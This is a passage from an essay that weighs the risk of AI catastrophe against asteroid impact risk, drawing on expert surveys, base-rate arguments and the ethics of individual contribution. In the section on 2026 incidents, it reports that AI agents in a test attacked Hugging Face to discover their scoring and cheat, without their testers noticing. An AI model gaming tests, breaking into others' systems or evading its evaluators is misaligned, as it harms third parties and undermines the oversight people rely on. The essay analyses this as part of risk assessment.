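Thorstad's doubts about distant future lives therefore apply to Matheny's estimate too. But the $120,000 figure leaves out smaller impacts, which on average kill more people over time than extinction-level impacts do. Newberry, in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth Objects*, updates Matheny's work by studying the searches astronomers carried out instead of a hypothetical defence system.

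The case for the NEO Surveyor telescope holds even without counting future generations. UVA Darden's *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* reports on a model in which adding the telescope is worthwhile if each life is valued at more than $3 million, far less than US agencies assume.

### Who did the work

Actual spending was tiny compared with these estimates. Chapman wrote in 2004 that the world was spending a few million dollars a year on the impact hazard, mostly on Spaceguard. Two telescopes in New Mexico, with mirrors only a metre across, did most of the searching. Other professional observatories helped, and amateurs followed up the discoveries.

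Costs rose when the work moved to smaller objects and to deflection. A 2010 US National Academies report, summarised in AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, estimated that finding 90% of the 140-metre objects and testing a deflection mission would cost $250 million a year for a little under a decade. DART cost $324.5 million in total, about a dollar per American.

Assessing the risk sometimes depended on one person's observations. In January 2004, some experts believed for a few hours that a newly found asteroid 30 metres wide had a 10% to 25% chance of hitting the northern hemisphere within days. They were considering a public announcement when an amateur astronomer made observations that ruled out the impact. The asteroid was much farther away than they had thought.

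Most people had no part in this work and didn't need to. Lack of control probably had little to do with why they ignored asteroids, though the argument for ignoring AI depends on that being the reason. Morrison and colleagues expected, based on research into other hazards, that people would think of nature as benign, wait for personal experience of a disaster, and pay more attention to how unlikely an impact was than to how bad it would be. Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, has described asteroids as a "dreadful" hazard partly because they seem uncontrollable, and society often spends more to avoid hazards of that kind.

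Ignoring asteroids was reasonable for most individuals, partly because large impacts are rare. People who gave them no thought before 1980 came to no harm, although nobody was protecting them. Since then, a few astronomers have been able to handle the problem for everyone else, and some people propose the same division of labour for AI. But if NASA and Congress had also decided that asteroids deserved no attention, each of us would still face an estimated lifetime risk of about 1 in 70,000, and nobody would have tested a way to stop an asteroid heading for us.

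## How likely an AI catastrophe is compared with an asteroid impact

The rarity of large asteroid impacts justifies ignoring AI only if an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, and about 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours. By his estimates, a catastrophe from AI is about 100,000 times more likely.

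The asteroid figure has much better support than the AI figure. It is based on craters and telescope surveys, and astronomers can check it by counting more asteroids. Ord's figure for AI is his own judgement, based on arguments about machines that nobody has built, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

But even an error of that size wouldn't close the gap. A sceptic who thinks Ord exaggerated the danger a thousandfold would put it at 1 in 10,000, which is still 100 times the asteroid figure. To bring the two level, the sceptic would have to put the AI risk at 1 in a million. If they think there is a 50% chance that somebody will build an AI this century that is capable of killing everyone, they must also believe that such an AI would have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of doing so. If they are 99.9% sure that nobody will build one, they must still be 99.9% sure that it wouldn't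 kill everyone if somebody did build it.

Sceptics also have to allow for being wrong. Suppose a sceptic thinks the risk is zero, but gives a 1% chance that the people who put it at 1% are right. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 1 in a million would mean giving those people only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and few people can be that sure about the future of a technology. But the same calculation would make any prophesied disaster a serious risk if the prophecy had a 1% chance of being right, so it matters whether the people making estimates about AI deserve even that much trust.

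### What forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

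A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair if we want a single estimate, but even 1% is 10,000 times Ord's figure for asteroids. The comparison is inexact because the question set no deadline, while Ord's figure covers a century.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey with those of 241 language models. The models' answer adds very little to the researchers' answers, because the models learned from human writing, including writing about what experts think.

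Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, tend to be less worried about an AI catastrophe than AI experts are. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and had the groups discuss their reasons, hoping their views would converge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't.

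The institute has since tried again with a smaller group, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). In spring 2026 it also put new questions to a larger panel, which it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel's answers below come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The 2022 figures for natural catastrophes come from Wash Park Prophet (2023), a personal blog.

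| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | A natural catastrophe other than disease does so | 0.09% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A natural catastrophe other than disease does so | 0.05% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 5% |
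| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.4% |
| Concerned group of the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Sceptical group of the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% |

Most of these figures concern a disaster that would leave most people alive, so we should compare them with impacts smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs. The early estimate was that an impact killing 1.5 billion people happens once every 500,000 years, which gives about a 0.015% chance of one by 2100. The 2026 superforecasters put the chance of a comparable AI disaster about 160 times higher, and the experts put it more than 300 times higher.

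The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, where extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Even the sceptics among the 22 gave an existential catastrophe from AI a 0.12% chance, about 1,200 times Ord's figure for asteroids.

Some people who work on AI give much higher numbers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave only a 2% chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence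 Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, that is at least as much of a problem for someone who says 1 in a million as for someone who says 10%, because the person giving the lower number claims to know that the danger is almost absent.

### How experts are selected

People who study AI catastrophe often chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and another, Neel Nanda, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The organisation behind the interviews admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The audience at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied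 had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times what AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023.

Other researchers may lean optimistic, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone might refuse to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This could bias the surveys' risk estimates in either direction, because someone who expects rapid progress may expect AI to cure more diseases but also to become powerful enough to be dangerous sooner.

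About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer, and those most interested in the risk may have been more likely to reply. The researchers checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also think their latest sample has too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. Portfolio reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but they are similar enough that a 56-year gap should make us doubt how carefully respondents considered their answers. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern,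 only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because people may worry most about harms they think are more likely.

These biases are a good reason not to trust the figure of 10%, but they would have to exaggerate the risk 100,000 times for the true figure to be 1 in a million. A sceptic could reply that people who think something is extremely unlikely often just write 1%. Some AI researchers may well have done that. The superforecasters probably didn't, since they were willing to answer 0.05% for natural catastrophes. But they have no track record of predicting events decades away, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

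### Is the base rate of extinction zero?

Some critics prefer to base estimates on history rather than opinion. They argue that because humanity has never gone extinct, any estimate should start from a base rate of zero.

By that reasoning, a healthy 30-year-old should start by assuming he will never die, since he never has. The risk from asteroids would also be zero, because no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but nobody estimates asteroid risk that way.

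Our survival shows that natural risks can't be very high. Our species has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the chance of surviving that long is (1−r)²⁰⁰⁰. At a risk of 1% a century, that chance is about 1 in 500 million, so the risk was almost certainly lower. At 0.1% a century it is about 14%, and at 0.01% about 82%. Our survival is therefore about as likely with a very small risk as with no risk at all.

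This argument has another weakness, which philosophers call observer selection. Anyone who looks at their own species' record will find that it has survived, however dangerous its past was, because an extinct species has nobody left to look. Imagine 100 safe planets where every civilisation survives and 100 dangerous planets where 90 civilisations die out. All 110 surviving civilisations have the same record of survival, including the ten that were lucky. A survivor who reasons that they could have been on any of the 110 planets will conclude that theirs is probably safe, since 100 of them are. A survivor who thinks that their own existence is no evidence of which kind of planet they are on will leave the odds at 50–50. Philosophers disagree about which of them is right.

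Evidence from craters on the Moon largely avoids this problem, because the craters would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. The problem hardly arises for AI. No past century had an AI that could have killed everyone, so our survival to date is very little evidence about whether we would survive one.

### Choosing a reference class

Since no past case is quite like advanced AI, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries several reference classes. These are some of his estimates of the chance of extinction over 50 years:

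| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.00539% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AI systems so far | 0.0718% | 0 to 0.104% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Species that faced a much more intelligent newcomer | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |

The lowest average, about 0.005%, is the most favourable to the sceptic, but it is still about 100 times the chance of an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs over the same 50 years, which is 1 in 2 million. A few high figures pull that average up. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean, which those figures affect less, is only about seven times the chance of the impact. So a person who groups AI with asteroids and exploding stars can argue that the two risks are fairly close. But they would have to explain why AI belongs in that group, since an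 asteroid can't plan or respond to attempts to stop it.

The class of past inventions looks more natural, but its figures depend heavily on a mathematical assumption. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the method estimates the chance that the next one will cause one as 0.5/(n+1). That is 0.61% with 81 inventions, about 6% with seven, and 50% with none, which is an absurd starting point. Much of the final estimate comes from that starting point, and the rest depends on which inventions we count as threatening. Freitas-Groff acknowledges both problems.

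The highest estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe come from comparing AI's relationship to humans with humans' relationship to other animals. Many large species died out soon after people arrived and began hunting them and taking over their land. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would treat humans similarly.

The averages differ more than a thousandfold between classes. Freitas-Groff thinks a reasonable starting estimate for extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This range is too wide for a government to use in deciding how much to spend, but it makes it hard to claim that history supports treating AI as no more dangerous than asteroids.

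### A rate that people can change

Large asteroid impacts have occurred at a steady enough rate that the past 100 million years are a useful guide to the next century, and our forecasts don't affect that rate. AI systems, by contrast, change from month to month, and beliefs about the danger can affect how people build them. A decade without an AI catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about the following decade, when the systems might be far more capable.

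A forecast of AI catastrophe may already account for people's efforts to prevent it. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason to do nothing, it would undermine one of the assumptions behind them.

Insider.gr reports that both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the 2026 panel thought the risk would be much lower if AI advanced more slowly, because society would have time to adapt. When the institute asked them to assume rapid progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled.

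### What the 2026 incidents show

The AI Impacts survey and the institute's spring questions both came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat on it. OpenAI's researchers did not know about the attack at the time, and other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

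These incidents show that AI agents can break into other people's computers without permission, work together in large numbers and go unnoticed by the people testing them. Anyone who thought such behaviour was only science fiction should take the risk more seriously now. But the agents were trying to do well on a test. They didn't try to kill anyone, and the attack doesn't show that they could have or that people couldn't have stopped them.

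How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely they are if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. If a sceptic thinks they are three times as likely, the sceptic's odds should triple, from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Someone who started at 10% and made the same assumption would go up to 25%. A sceptic can therefore stay fairly calm about news that alarms people who were already worried.

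Small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen, and Freitas-Groff tried something similar for AI. He fitted several curves to the frequency of serious AI incidents to estimate how often one would kill eight billion people. This gave the 0.0718% in the table, but he calls the method tenuous and says the curves fit poorly. Impacts of all sizes involve the same physics, whereas an AI that cheats on a test might have very little in common with one that could kill everyone.

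### The asteroid test

Some people use asteroid risk to set a limit on how much risk humans may create. Around 2000, the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a reaction and consume the Earth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that people involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed what he calls the "asteroid test".

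The test for whether a man-made risk is acceptable starts from the estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits Earth once every 100 million years. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction from one is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. On the looser version of the test, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. The stricter version requires it to be far below that.

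Kent objects that one danger doesn't justify adding another. He writes that everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that they would have died eventually anyway. He adds that the test treats asteroid risk as either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate, although people were already considering ways to reduce it. The deflection of the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 strengthens this objection.

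Kent also thinks tiny probabilities make it hard to see how much harm a risk does on average. One group of physicists had calculated that the collider had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and they called this limit safe. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He accepts that the true risk could have been zero, but the physicists had claimed that their limit was reassuring enough by itself.

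Kent compares this with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. For a risk to everyone, the limit would have to be about 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year to allow the same number of expected deaths. That seems far too strict for AI. Governments accept roads and medicines that kill some people because they help many more, and AI might do much more good than a physics experiment. Kent agrees that large benefits can justify a risk, but points out that they don't make it negligible.

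Most estimates of AI risk would exceed even the looser asteroid test's limit of 1 in a billion a year. A sceptic's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century is about 1 in a million a year, which is 1,000 times that limit. Ng's hypothetical 1 in 10 million a century is equal to the limit, so AI would fail the stricter version of the test even on his figure.

Russell derives a similar limit from the risk we accept from nuclear power. In late 2025, he told Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that if we accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% a century, which is the same as Ord's estimate and just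 as disputable.

Russell's limit requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a nuclear meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, the limit for extinction would have to be about 1 in 80 trillion a year to keep expected deaths equal. By that standard, Russell is asking for far less safety than we already expect from nuclear power.

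These limits are useful only if somebody can show that a technology meets them. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would have produced such a number. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. Scientists did have good physical reasons to think a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has an equally strong argument that advanced AI will be safe, so a company that claimed to meet Russell's limit today would have no better basis for its number than Compton had.

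## Whether one person can change the odds

A person could accept that AI is far more dangerous than asteroids and still ignore it because they think nothing they do will make a difference. This is the first premise of the dismissal. A few companies build the most advanced AI, and one outsider's research or phone call is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. But an act with a tiny chance of success can still be worth doing if success would do enormous good. Philosophers have argued about such acts for decades, mostly using voting and eating meat as examples.

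### Sharing out the credit

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to measure one person's effect by dividing what a group achieves by the number of people in it. This is the first of his "five mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can raise the lift and save them all. A fifth person could join the four, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If five people share the credit for a hundred lives, each saves 20, which would suggest that the fifth should join. But then the ten others would die, even though the four could have saved the miners without help.

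Dividing the credit can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose saving a hundred people takes four rescuers, only four are available, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. If that person leaves, all hundred die, but dividing the credit favors leaving because their share of the rescue is only 25 lives. Parfit instead asks how many more people live if a person acts than if they don't. The answer is zero for an unneeded fifth rescuer and a hundred for each of the four who are needed. Those four answers can add up to 400 because each is a guide to one person's decision, not a share of the credit.

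Someone considering a job in AI safety should ask what would happen if they turned it down. If the employer would hire somebody almost as good, taking the job makes little difference, however important the work is.

Parfit originally thought that people sometimes ought to contribute because of what a group achieves together, even if no single contribution changes anything. Four years later, he withdrew this view in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". On his later view, if one person's work on AI had no chance of changing anything, the group's success would give that person no reason to join the group, so it matters a lot whether the chance is really zero.

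### Thresholds and slack

In many cases nothing happens until enough people act. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that each person's act can still matter on average. The blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) explains Kagan's reasoning with the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who doesn't know their place in the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is one death on average. The average is the same for any threshold N, because 1/N × N = 1.

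Much of what might reduce AI risk is also all or nothing. A bill passes or fails, and a researcher finds a dangerous fault either before the system is released or too late.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks this appeal to averages fails because a system can be insensitive to what one person does. A butcher, for example, may throw away unsold chickens and order the same number every week unless sales drop sharply. A customer who knows this can be nearly certain that one purchase won't change the order. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a similar problem about whether people should, for instance, cycle instead of driving. She thinks expected-value calculations face a dilemma here and argues for an "imperfect" view. In moral philosophy, an imperfect duty leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

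Budolfson has a good objection to assuming that the average applies to everybody, but slack doesn't make every act useless. If the butcher changes his order only after losing 100 sales, few customers trigger a change, but each change is larger. As long as his orders follow his sales in the long run, a customer who has no idea how close the butcher is to changing them can still expect to have the average effect. A customer with good evidence that the butcher is nowhere near a change can expect to have much less.

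### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Elections are the best place to test these ideas because polls show how close the vote is to the threshold. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used forecasts made a week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that the state's vote would then be tied. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

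Eight years later, Gelman (2016) estimated that the chance of one vote deciding the election ranged from 1 in a million in the best-placed states to 1 in 5 million in Maine, and told people in states like Wyoming and Idaho to forget about deciding the result. Kagan's reasoning works in the close states. Budolfson's works in safe states like Wyoming, where voters know their vote won't change the result, just as customers know their purchase won't change the butcher's order.

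Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to the average American, and one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The vote is then worth less than a hundredth of a cent to the person who casts it. But the victory would be worth $300 billion to 300 million Americans, so the vote is worth $5,000 to the country. If the voter has only a 60% chance of being right about which candidate is better, the vote is still worth $1,000, which is a 60% chance of gaining $5,000 minus a 40% chance of losing the same amount.

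Parfit reached the same conclusion with an older estimate of 1 in 100 million for the chance that one vote decides the election, and a population of 200 million. On those figures, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Some philosophers had said that chances so small should be ignored. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) replied that people who ignored them would have no reason to contribute to countless public goods.

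The expected benefit of a vote stays roughly the same as the electorate grows. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) explains that doubling the number of voters roughly halves the chance of deciding an election but doubles the number of people who benefit. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Toby Ord says he can prove that the chance of one vote deciding an election is never much below one in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the distribution of likely results has a single peak.

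In an election with a million voters where the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, about 500,000 possible vote totals would give the underdog victory. The average probability of each is 10% divided by 500,000, or 1 in 5 million. If the probability distribution over vote totals has a single peak, on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any one of those totals, so the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 5 million.

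*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) concludes that concern for others makes it rational for a typical person to vote, even in a large election. It adds that each vote is more likely to matter when fewer people vote, which gives people more reason to turn out. Something similar may be true of AI safety, where each extra person probably matters more when few people work on it.

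### Ten thousand people and one percentage point

Nobody has data on how much one person can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, so we have to start from an assumption. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI risk and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%. Each person's equal share of that reduction is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, each of the 10,000 would save an average of 8,200 lives.

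The benefit to any one of them is too small to make anyone change jobs. For someone who values their own life at $10 million, about what US agencies assume, a one-in-a-million better chance of survival is worth $10, or 25 cents for each year of a 40-year career. If they value a partner and three children as much as themselves, it is worth $50.

Like Barak's advice, the dismissal is therefore strong for people who care only about themselves and their families but weak for people who also care about strangers. If the new career costs someone $500,000 in lost pay, they give up about $61 for each life they save on average.

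A benefit can count even if nobody notices it. When one person lowers the risk by one in a million, each of 8.2 billion people becomes very slightly safer without feeling any different. Parfit considers a similar case, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which may be too little for him to notice, but together the pints relieve terrible thirst. The men would get no water if every donor held back a pint because nobody would miss it.

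### Less favourable assumptions

The one-percentage-point figure is invented and may be far too high. Even if it is right, the equal share may exaggerate what one more person would add, because people usually try the most promising ideas first. If quadrupling the number of people working on the risk only doubles the reduction they achieve, the next person to join the 10,000 would lower the risk by half the average, saving 4,100 lives. On the same assumption, someone joining a field of only 100 people would save 41,000.

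Work meant to reduce the risk may also increase it. Safety research might make AI products easier to sell, or make a company confident enough to move faster. If a new recruit has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average benefit falls by four-fifths, to 820 lives. At even odds it falls to zero, though the recruit's work could still do a great deal of good or harm. That would be a reason to find out which kinds of work help before doing more of them.

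The whole effort may also achieve very little. If all 10,000 people together lower the risk by only one in a million, each saves 0.82 lives on average.

| Assumption | One person's effect on the risk | Average lives saved | Value of own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,200 | $10 |
| As above, but a new recruit has half the average effect | 1 in 2 million | 4,100 | $5 |
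| As above, with a 40% chance of doing equal harm | 1 in 10 million | 820 | $1 |
| 10,000 people lower the risk by only one in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 | a tenth of a cent |

Saving 0.82 lives is a poor result for a whole career, though it would be excellent for an afternoon's work. If each person saved lives another 40 years, the total is about 33 years of life. At about $100 per year of life, a $3,300 donation to the best global health charities would do as much good.

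Someone who instead gave those charities $400,000 over a career would save about 4,000 years of life, equivalent to 100 lives. For the 10,000 people to each match that, they would need to lower the risk by about 0.012 percentage points in total, roughly an eightieth of the original assumption. That seems achievable if the risk is several percent and people can do anything about it. If the risk is as small as Ng thinks, that is impossible, because there isn't that much risk to remove.

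### What a researcher can do

In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He then said he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI because he thought an AI lab was the best place to do it (BetaKit, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). In September he instead launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI and encourage ways of reducing them (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). He founded it with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, it is hiring dozens of theorists, and its first $10 million came from the American funder Coefficient Giving (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). Its research begins in January 2027, so there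 are no results to judge yet.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is on the institute's advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but if he means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the figure is 820,000. Either way, it is the total for all the mathematicians involved. With 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be 8,200 lives each, the same as in the first row of the table. His 0.1% is an assumption, like the figures in the table.

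The institute could achieve far less than that and still justify its starting budget. If saving a year of life costs $100, $10 million given to health charities would save about 2,500 lives of 40 years each. The institute would match that by lowering the risk by 1 in 3.3 million.

According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety in the short term than better mathematics. But that doesn't mean he should work on a treaty, because a skilled mathematician may have no influence over diplomats. Tsimerman also gave up less by changing fields than it might seem, since he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

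His decision has already affected at least one other person. Gowers had avoided thinking hard about extinction because he feared it would confront him with moral responsibilities he didn't want. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wondered how he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He began to examine the subject properly when he agreed to join the panel. He remains very unsure how worried to be, but he has now written about it for people who avoid the subject as he did.

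His account also suggests that some people find the first premise easy to believe because, if they are powerless, they have no responsibilities to face. This doesn't make the premise false, and one man's confession isn't evidence about everyone else, but people should check a belief more carefully when it excuses them from something difficult.

### What an employee can do

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data, before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told interviewers that he had at first just decided to leave and only later realised that resigning might itself be useful. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at the company for four months and left before he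 was entitled to any of his shares.

The resignation probably had almost no direct effect on AI development, because Anthropic can hire somebody else. Its public effect was much larger. His post received more than 100 million views, and although one person can account for several of them, few researchers have ever had such a large audience. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, recommended the thread.

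Coxon may also have made the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI more likely to call for a slower pace, but OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and nobody knows what the two men would have done if he had stayed quiet. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but feared what it would do under pressure, so his warning gave regulators no particular breach to investigate.

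Unlike outsiders, employees can report faults, refuse work they think is dangerous, and tell the public what people inside the company believe. They can resign only once, however, while an employee who stays can keep objecting. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Any one of them could reasonably think that leaving would change nothing, but the company could not continue if they all stopped work.

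A group of employees at leading AI companies have tried to act together through an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the United States to build the infrastructure to pause or slow AI development. BetaKit reports that Tsimerman was happy to see it. Signing the letter doesn't itself slow anything down, because only a government could arrange what the signatories want, and it is too early to say whether they will get it. But each signature shows other employees that they wouldn't be alone if they spoke up.

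### What voters and bystanders can do

Suppose one presidential candidate's policies would leave the risk of extinction 0.1 percentage points lower than the other's. A voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election would save 0.82 lives on average by voting for that candidate. That equals the figure for a whole career in the last row of the table, and voting takes perhaps an hour. For the average American, whose chance of deciding the election is 1 in 60 million, the figure would be 0.14 lives.

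A voter would need to know which candidate would lower the risk and by how much, but the candidates' AI policies may be similar or vague. With only a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the voter in the close state would save 0.16 lives on average. Voters in safe states have almost no chance of deciding a presidential election, though Gelman still recommends voting there because the size of a victory can matter. They can also write to their representatives. A letter's effect is much harder to estimate than a vote's, but politicians receive far fewer letters than votes.

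A bystander with no relevant skills, no job in AI and no vote in a close election can still give money or encourage someone better placed to get involved. Jessica Wang, a mathematician who has moved towards AI safety, gave Gowers a book about the danger at a conference dinner, and he read it within 24 hours. Wang was not a bystander, but a bystander could also give a friend a book.

A bystander may also do more good somewhere else. Someone who gives all they can spare to a malaria charity has a good reason to leave AI to others, as most people left asteroids to a small number of astronomers. This fits Nefsky's idea of an imperfect duty, since a person can be obliged to do some good without having to work on every serious problem. Doing good elsewhere is a better reason for doing nothing about AI than saying that nobody can do anything.

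### Futility, free riding and waiting for others

People who say "There's no point in my doing anything" are sometimes right. Suppose the miners' lift needs four people on the platform. A sixth person adds nothing if five are already there, and two people waste their time if no one else will ever come. A person in either position on AI should spend their effort elsewhere and has no reason to feel guilty about it.

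Free riding is different because the contribution would help. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person who values their own life at $10 million, whether or not they do any of the work. Doing their own share gains them only $10. A selfish person should therefore leave the work to others, but should also welcome a $100 tax on everyone to pay for it.

Parfit calls the tax a political solution, because people no longer have to choose whether to contribute. He points out that campaigning for the tax raises the same problem, since that work also benefits everyone. He thinks this matters less in a well-organised democracy, where people may only have to understand the problem and vote. It is worse between countries, because no world government can make them contribute, and he gives the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. A treaty on AI would face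 the same difficulty.

Other people are willing to contribute but are waiting for someone else to start. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the danger but keep racing because they believe no other company will act responsibly. If competitors think the same about Anthropic, all the companies could prefer to slow down and still keep racing. Parfit suggests that people in this position could each promise to act if everyone else does. He admits that a large group will rarely reach unanimous agreement. A few AI companies might find it easier, provided they could check that the others kept their word.

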